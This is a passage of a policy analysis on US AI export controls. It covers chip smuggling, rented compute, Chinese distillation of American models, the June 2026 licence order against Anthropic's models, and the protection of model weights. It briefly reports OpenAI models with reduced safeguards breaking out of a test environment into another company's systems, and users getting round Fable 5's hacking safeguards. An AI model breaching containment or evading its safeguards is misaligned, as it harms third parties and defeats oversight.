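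## Whether blocking one route moves the contest to another

The case for protecting all four AI inputs together depends on its supporters' claim that a rival who cannot get one will make up for it with another. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on what Chinese laboratories do when they run short of chips.

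### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes if people can use one in place of the other, and complements if people use them together. Gas and electric heaters are substitutes, so a gas shortage makes electric heaters more valuable. Cars and petrol are complements, so a petrol shortage makes cars less valuable.

A chip control makes American models more worth copying if a laboratory can use their answers in place of chips. A government that guards only chips will then soon have to guard models too. If the laboratory needs chips to make any use of what it copies, the control makes copying less worthwhile.

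A simple formula shows why both can be partly true:

effective compute = number of chips × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets out of each calculation, through better model designs, training methods and data. Suppose an American laboratory has 100,000 chips and an equally efficient Chinese one has 10,000. The Chinese laboratory could make up for having fewer chips by becoming ten times as efficient. But an improvement that doubles efficiency is equivalent to 100,000 extra chips for the American laboratory and only 10,000 for the Chinese one. The shortage therefore makes the Chinese laboratory need such improvements more, while it gains less from each one.

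### How long efficiency takes to make up for chips

If efficiency grows by a fixed factor every year, the time a laboratory needs to offset a shortage is:

years = log(chip deficit) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

For a tenfold deficit and a threefold yearly gain, this comes to about 2.1 years.

The threefold figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach and colleagues tracked the falling cost of running open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares it with two similar figures. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a fourfold yearly gain.

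Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, though different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, examines how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls.

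| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Time to offset a tenfold chip deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | Epoch AI's eight-month halving | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's higher figure | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI, for followers | 7 months |

Three- to tenfold a year is a reasonable current range, which would keep a follower with a tenth of the chips roughly one to two years behind. This does not predict when China will catch up, because the leader keeps improving as well.

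The same reasoning shortens the lead to expect from the real gap in compute. On chips alone, the sixteenfold American advantage in training compute that IFP estimated implies a lead of nearly two years. But a Chinese laboratory trains with today's methods, many of them public, and gets more from each chip than an American laboratory did two years ago. If efficiency triples each year, the expected lead falls to about a year, and if it grows tenfold, to about nine months. IFP puts the actual lead at six and a half months. The remaining difference of two to seven months must therefore come from distillation and everything else the calculation leaves out.

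Even that remainder is uncertain, because Epoch AI suspects that most of the efficiency gain comes from better data. Distillation is one way to get better data, so some of the efficiency that analysts measure in Chinese models may come from training on the answers of American models.

### Smuggled chips

For a company barred from buying a chip, the closest substitute is the same chip bought from a smuggler. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated this trade in two ways. The first adds up chips diverted outside China, according to indictments and news reports, and scales up the total to account for undiscovered cases, giving about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their typical sales, giving about 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two into a middle estimate of 660,000.

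The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's middle guess is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it. The known allegations come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of them:

- **Supermicro:** the US Justice Department indicted several employees of this American server maker, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. The indictment states outright that $510 million worth arrived there.
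- **Megaspeed:** this Singaporean cloud company has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites.

Neither case proves the full quantity, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not be in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites separate evidence from trade records, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

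Smuggling seems to have grown as legal supply shrank. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled compute rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China in the three months after Washington began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the compute China had obtained from legal H20s. This fits the substitution argument, but some of the trade would have happened anyway, because buyers mostly wanted the B200, a far faster chip that they could not have bought legally even before April.

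Congress is close to passing a law against chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location trackers or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the annual defence act, and that he was the last leader whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, but it has yet to vote on this one.

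Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Three days before Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location for US government audits. On the day of Scott's decision, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the company's compliance with export controls.

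The bill would probably have caught a shortfall like Megaspeed's, but not soon. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds that the version a House committee approved in March would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that Commerce could accept "periodic" inspections, which, unlike surprise visits, give an operator time to prepare.

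### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use American chips located abroad over the internet. This was generally legal until November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Tencent had signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200 chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models in Southeast Asia. Tencent's chips are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, around 45 times the threshold at which BIS now requires a licence. Carnegie also reported that many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years.

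Nobody publishes how much US computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips whose owners do not rent them out, chips sold to China and chips set aside for America's leading laboratories. Chinese companies plainly do not rent all of the remaining 9 million. The lower figure is the sum of reported deals, and King thinks the true number is close to it. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million using a different method.

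The low estimate for rental and the middle estimate for smuggling add up to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Judging by Epoch AI's comparison of that total with the known smuggling cases, China had obtained about 1.2 million by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Rental and smuggling therefore roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies would otherwise have had. This is the clearest evidence that blocking one route moves the contest to another, but the demand moved only from legally imported chips to smuggled and rented ones. The evidence supports closing gaps in the controls on compute, but by itself it doesn't justify controls on data or researchers.

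BIS's rule of November 2026 applies to rented compute indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Johor starts renting more than the permitted amount of compute to a Chinese company, its owner needs a licence, even if the chips arrived years ago for another purpose. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. Commerce may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

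The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed but the Senate has not, would go further by letting Commerce license remote use itself. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) cites Aaron Bartnick of Columbia University on how this authority could directly cover the rental of computing power. Limits on remote access are more likely to become law through the defence act, because it is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against remote access. The AI Overwatch Act would also bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

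Early signs suggest that the November rule will hurt Chinese AI developers. Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, according to people familiar with the matter whom Reuters interviewed for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7 per cent, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall may have had other causes.

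It is not obvious which route Chinese companies would take next. Moonshot and others could buy smuggled chips, but these cost more, and investigators have recently broken up several large smuggling operations. Chinese companies could also use the H200s that Washington has approved. The 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong would replace nearly all the rented compute in King's low estimate, but the Chinese government has not let them in because it fears dependence on Nvidia. Its decision to leave this easy route unused is a counterexample to the argument for protecting all four inputs, which holds that a rival will take the easiest route that remains open.

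### The distillation record

Unlike smuggling and rental, distillation replaces one input with another. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers or use the stronger model to grade its work. Either way, the stronger model's weights never leave their owner's servers. The technique is common and often legitimate. OpenAI offers customers tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it for its open model Olmo 3. But American companies object to competitors who distil their models without permission.

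In February 2026, three American companies said publicly that others had been collecting their models' answers. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had done so in breach of its restrictions. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign, without naming a company. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those messages to MiniMax. All three American companies compete, or may compete, with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls.

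Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimated that the Claude exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation*, published by the Center for a New American Security in June 2026, compares this estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. The report says each company's share would still be larger "by orders of magnitude", but an equal split among the three companies would make each share about 8 to 21 times as large. MiniMax's share was much larger than an equal split, and the other two companies' shares were smaller.

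Four hundred billion tokens is just over 1 per cent of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train a version of V4. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining, but it could supply much of the data for the later training that teaches a model to reason or write software.

CNAS also argues that distillation saves Chinese developers chip capacity, because American data centres generate the answers. That saving is probably small. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a laboratory that generated 400 billion tokens with its own model would need about 0.4 per cent of the compute for a 33-trillion-token training run. But those answers would be no better than its own model could produce. Distillation mainly replaces the compute and research that made the American model better.

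### Washington's response

On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios argued that these entities could sell products that seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out safety measures.

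On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cyber security agency, issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Lambert's figure is more precise but covers only the Claude exchanges. The agencies recommended that American developers improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected distillation and share intelligence with one another.

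Beijing rejects the accusation. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

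Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations on 23 July. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the list over distillation. Most of the practical response had come from companies such as Anthropic, which added new safeguards that month.

Just Security's article urges the government to start with the Entity List and move to financial sanctions if the companies do not stop. It accepts that listed companies could still rent chips abroad, and that Beijing could retaliate by cutting off critical minerals. Z.AI's record also raises doubts about listing. BIS listed the company in January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The agencies still named it 20 months later, although some of the conduct they describe may predate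 the listing. Listing a company does little to stop people from asking a chatbot questions under another name.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The September advisory called it the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reason to favor their own account, since the official's view supports tougher measures and people close to Chinese developers would rather credit their engineers.

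CNAS largely agrees with the agencies. Its main argument is that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much effort on distillation if it were not worthwhile. CNAS also cites Chinese researchers who have complained about their industry's reliance on "shortcuts", and an Epoch AI experiment in which distillation improved models on particular tests. It adds that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, so its developers may get such data from American models instead.

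This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it does not show how much. CNAS concedes that measuring the effect properly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding and lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, because answers in science and coding may be easier to copy, but so could companies using scarce chips to train the skills customers pay for.

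The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents includes an example of ordinary distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make breakthroughs. A laboratory that copies answers can stay close behind the leader but needs another method to overtake it.

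The best evidence on the size of the effect is the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights that was planned for November. According to one of Reuters' sources, better American safeguards against distillation are part of the reason it has not appeared, and the new limits on rented chips could push it into 2027. If so, Z.AI was relying on both American chips and answers from American models, and losing one made the other harder to do without. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4 instead, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. One anonymous source and one company's claim are thin evidence, but they suggest that Chinese developers can replace some of what they lose with better engineering, though with a delay.

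The chip shortage among Chinese developers also suggests that distillation cannot fully replace chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concluded that too little compute was holding them back. It cited an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry. Moonshot expects the loss of foreign compute to double the time between its releases.

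### How far behind Chinese models are

If Chinese laboratories could fully replace the chips they lack, their models would be as good as American ones. Whether the models are that good depends a great deal on the test used to compare them.

Kimi K3 did very well in general rankings when Moonshot released it in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the rating service Arena's tests of front-end coding, such as web page design. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had concluded that China had caught up.

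A test by the American and British governments the same month gave a different picture. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute examined only the model's skill at hacking, which is harder to fake with a polished answer. CAISI (2026) published the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
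| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 | Step 11 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 | Not given |
| Taking full control through known flaws in the Chrome browser's code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | Not given |

The network would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It had no active defenders, and its designers had made sure an attack could succeed. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured the most those models could do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get. Moonshot's own safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 depends on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than the scores of the other models.

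The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that these results support the accusations of distillation. American companies limit how much their public models help hackers, so a laboratory that learned from those models would pick up less hacking skill. That is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into coding, which sells better.

Estimates in months fall between these extremes. In April CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The average for Chinese models since 2023 is about seven months, according to Just Security. Chinese developers have therefore gained a little ground at most.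 The American lead did not grow even though Washington tightened controls several times, and smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers did not come close to eliminating it.

All these figures predate Washington's limits on rented chips, and American companies were still strengthening their defences against distillation in October. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get licences. If Chinese releases slow over the following year, as Moonshot expects, the gap should widen, and compute will look more like an input that the others cannot replace. If releases continue every six months, Chinese laboratories will have found another source of chips or a better use for the ones they have.

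## Whether a model can be controlled like a chip

Despite smuggling, chip controls let US officials approve a buyer in Warsaw and refuse one in Shanghai. In June 2026 they tried to restrict access in a similar way to two AI models that customers were already using. They wanted to block foreign users, but as a result no customer, American or foreign, could use either model for two weeks.

### The order of 12 June

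The two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that limit its use for hacking, and Anthropic had just released it to the general public. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the licence requirement as the first known use of US export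 controls on a particular frontier model.

Officials believed that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking, while Anthropic considered the reported weakness minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's side from David Sacks, who said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so its warning would carry some weight. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm the report. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

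Anthropic's objections were mainly about procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier models from reaching the public. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

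Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order. These events gave Anthropic's supporters some reason to suspect a grudge, but they do not show that Commerce acted on one.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, probably because officials could see who would be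 using it.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. The company also promised to show future frontier models to the government before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating flaws in safeguards.

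### From controlling a file to controlling a service

The Framework for AI Diffusion, which BIS never enforced, would have controlled model weights. This is a fairly ordinary use of export law, because weights are a file and sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. But customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected them. It would have applied mainly to foreign employees who had access to the weights.

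To cover customers, Commerce had to treat access itself as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two kinds of transaction in the letter: sending the model out of the United States, and the "release of the model" to a foreign person. The second comes from the deemed-export rule.

Officials can control a chip by checking where it is being shipped, but nothing crosses a border when a company shows someone a technology, so the law goes by the person's nationality instead. That test works for an employer with forty foreign engineers whose papers are already on file, but the Commerce Department applied it to a service that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

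Companies that run online services usually know little about their customers' nationality. Phone numbers, payment cards and internet addresses suggest where customers are, but not their citizenship. Even a passport is not enough to determine who is a foreign person under US export law, because a French citizen with American permanent residence is not one. If Anthropic had 200 million users, a check with a 1% error rate would misclassify two million of them.

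Business customers are harder still to check. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into internal tools, sales systems and autonomous agents, which send requests without anybody logging in to Anthropic. A bank in Chicago might have a single account through which its staff in Toronto, Mumbai and London all use the model. Anthropic could check the bank's identity but would have to rely on the bank to know who was behind each request.

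Sorting customers by country would have been easier. Commerce could have told Anthropic to refuse anyone in China, Russia and a few other states. Some users would have disguised their location, but customers in the United States and allied countries would have kept their access. That order would also have fit the law Lutnick cited better.

### The legal authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a BIS regulation, lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its products will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

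BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve these letters. Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

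Neither provision fits the order well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to cover every foreigner. US export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

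The larger dispute is whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. Most of the existing material suggests that it does not:

- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if the customer receives no technology or source code.
- In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, because it does not reveal the technology.
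- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.
- BIS itself pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote use, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, which is odd if it already had the power.

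Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a customer who asks enough questions can train another model on the answers. It argues that the object-code exclusion defeats this reply, because the law already ignores the chance that somebody might laboriously recover technology from object code. The comparison is not exact, because Chinese companies have allegedly distilled Claude on a large scale, so extraction is more than a theoretical worry. Even so, this would justify limiting accounts that send enormous numbers of questions, but not banning ordinary foreign users such as a dentist in Toronto.

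Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to use controlled hacking software. Commerce could then require a licence for those answers without showing that access to the model is an export. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. To defend a total ban on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

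The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little to cancel. The legal question remains open, and BIS could use the same theory against another model. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* stresses that the June settlement covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

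BIS has since moved further into controlling services, but through hardware. WilmerHale sees the November 2026 rule on rented chips as a significant shift from the agency's older advice that supplying computing capacity is not subject to export rules. BIS has a stronger basis for this rule than it had with Fable 5, because the chips are physical goods that it already controls. The same rule repealed the 2025 control on weights, so there is now no published, general licence requirement for a closed model's weights or for access to the model.

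### Weights, access and open releases

Commerce could apply a licence to three different things, and it would work differently for each.

| | Weights on the developer's servers | Access through a service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a foreign user would get | The whole model | Answers, for as long as the account lasts | The whole model, permanently |
| What a licence can do | Stop a lawful transfer to a foreign customer, data centre or employee | Cut off service within hours, or limit it to approved customers | Delay or prevent the first release by a company under the government's control |
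| What a licence cannot do | Stop a thief | Reliably separate users by nationality, or take back answers already given | Recall copies, or stop a foreign company's release |
| What has to do the rest | The developer's own security | Checks on customers and monitoring of use | Testing before release, and better defences afterwards |

For closed weights the main danger is theft, and thieves do not apply for licences. The most common way to describe how well a developer protects its weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND. It set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

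1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically;
3. organised cybercrime groups, and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies;
5. the highest-priority operations of those same agencies.

RAND thought no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The Security Level 5 Task Force has since written a standard for that level. According to Just Security, the standard includes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, so the few people who can move raw weights would face much closer checks than other staff.

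Better hardware could reduce the number of people a developer has to trust. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank measures for protecting AI systems. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage as most important. Confidential computing came fourth. It keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, where even the machine's administrator should not be able to read them. A tamper-resistant device made specially to guard weights came eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business.

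The size of a frontier model also makes it harder to steal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than 12 hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 65 days. The cap would hardly affect customers, because one megabyte is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text. It would not stop an employee from carrying out a set of drives, which is why the higher security levels also cover buildings and staff.

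BIS can check that a chip is still in a data centre in Poland, and if it is there, nobody else has it. Model weights can be copied, so a developer can confirm that they are still on its servers without knowing whether somebody else has them too.

Access through a service is the easiest of the three to monitor and cut off, because the developer keeps the model and can watch how customers use it and close an account immediately. Nobody can switch off a smuggled H100 in this way. But the developer has to know who its customers are, and the fraudulent accounts that Chinese companies allegedly used to distil Claude must have passed whatever checks Anthropic then made.

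Neither kind of control covers accidents inside the developer's own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Requiring licences for foreign customers would not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models, and too little to how people deploy and contain them.

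Governments have the least control over open-weight models because they can intervene only before the developer publishes the weights. China's October draft would require a licence at that point, though most would be granted automatically. The 2025 US control excludes open-weight models. The United States has no power over the first release of a Chinese model in any case. It could try to stop Americans from using one, but that would not affect users in other countries.

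The open models also limit how much a government gains by controlling closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as Fable 5 sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. Open models will probably take longer to match its hacking ability, since Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking than in general rankings.

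### What the June order proved

When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The episode partly supports him. The order took effect within hours, whereas chip controls have leaked for four years. Anthropic complied even though it disagreed, and within three weeks it had added safeguards and agreed to show the government its future models. The government needed to write only one letter because only a few companies make frontier models and Anthropic controlled its own servers.

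Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order showed the opposite. They argue that nobody can contain a deployed model as if it were enriched uranium, because hundreds of millions of people depend on it. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers could run it anywhere. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to Washington. The advertising may well have been, but building a model takes longer than a day, so the releases would probably have happened anyway.

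Their complaint about the order's target is stronger. Commerce may have been worried about Chinese or Russian intelligence, but its order also blocked American hospitals, Canadian law firms and Anthropic's own engineers. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. Lutnick conceded the point about staff two weeks later, when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 controls.

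Both lessons are partly right because they concern different aims. The order showed that Washington can make an American company withdraw a model or delay its release, which is useful for gaining time to test the model or repair software before hackers can use the model. Export controls are supposed to let allies have a technology while keeping it from rivals, and the order did not show that Washington can do this with a model. The arrangement of 26 June came closer, since it gave a list of known organisations access and let each include its foreign staff, but all the organisations were American. Adding foreign organisations to the list would make it much like the trusted-operator scheme for data centres that BIS abandoned in 2025, and somebody would have to check each one.

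The method also works only on companies that are willing and able to comply. Lutnick's letter would have had no force against Z.ai or Moonshot, and a developer that had already published its weights could not have followed it.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' details with the government. *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called extensive safety testing a reasonable idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI also has a commercial reason to object, because it loses sales whenever a release is late.

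The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that Altman had told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick also reportedly warned Altman not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this arrangement as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. Formally it was a request that OpenAI accepted, and the limited phase lasted about two weeks. But the request came two weeks after the shutdown of Fable 5, and OpenAI had good reason to think it would receive a similar letter if it refused.

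In August officials finished the details of the voluntary review scheme that Trump ordered on 2 June, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House has kept the details secret. According to Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which draws on a report by Axios, the review covers closed frontier models and exempts open-source ones. If that is accurate, the government checks models that a developer could still switch off after release but not those that nobody could recall. Officials can defend this for now because the best American models are closed and the best open ones come from China, whose developers would not volunteer for an American review.

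By mid-October the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

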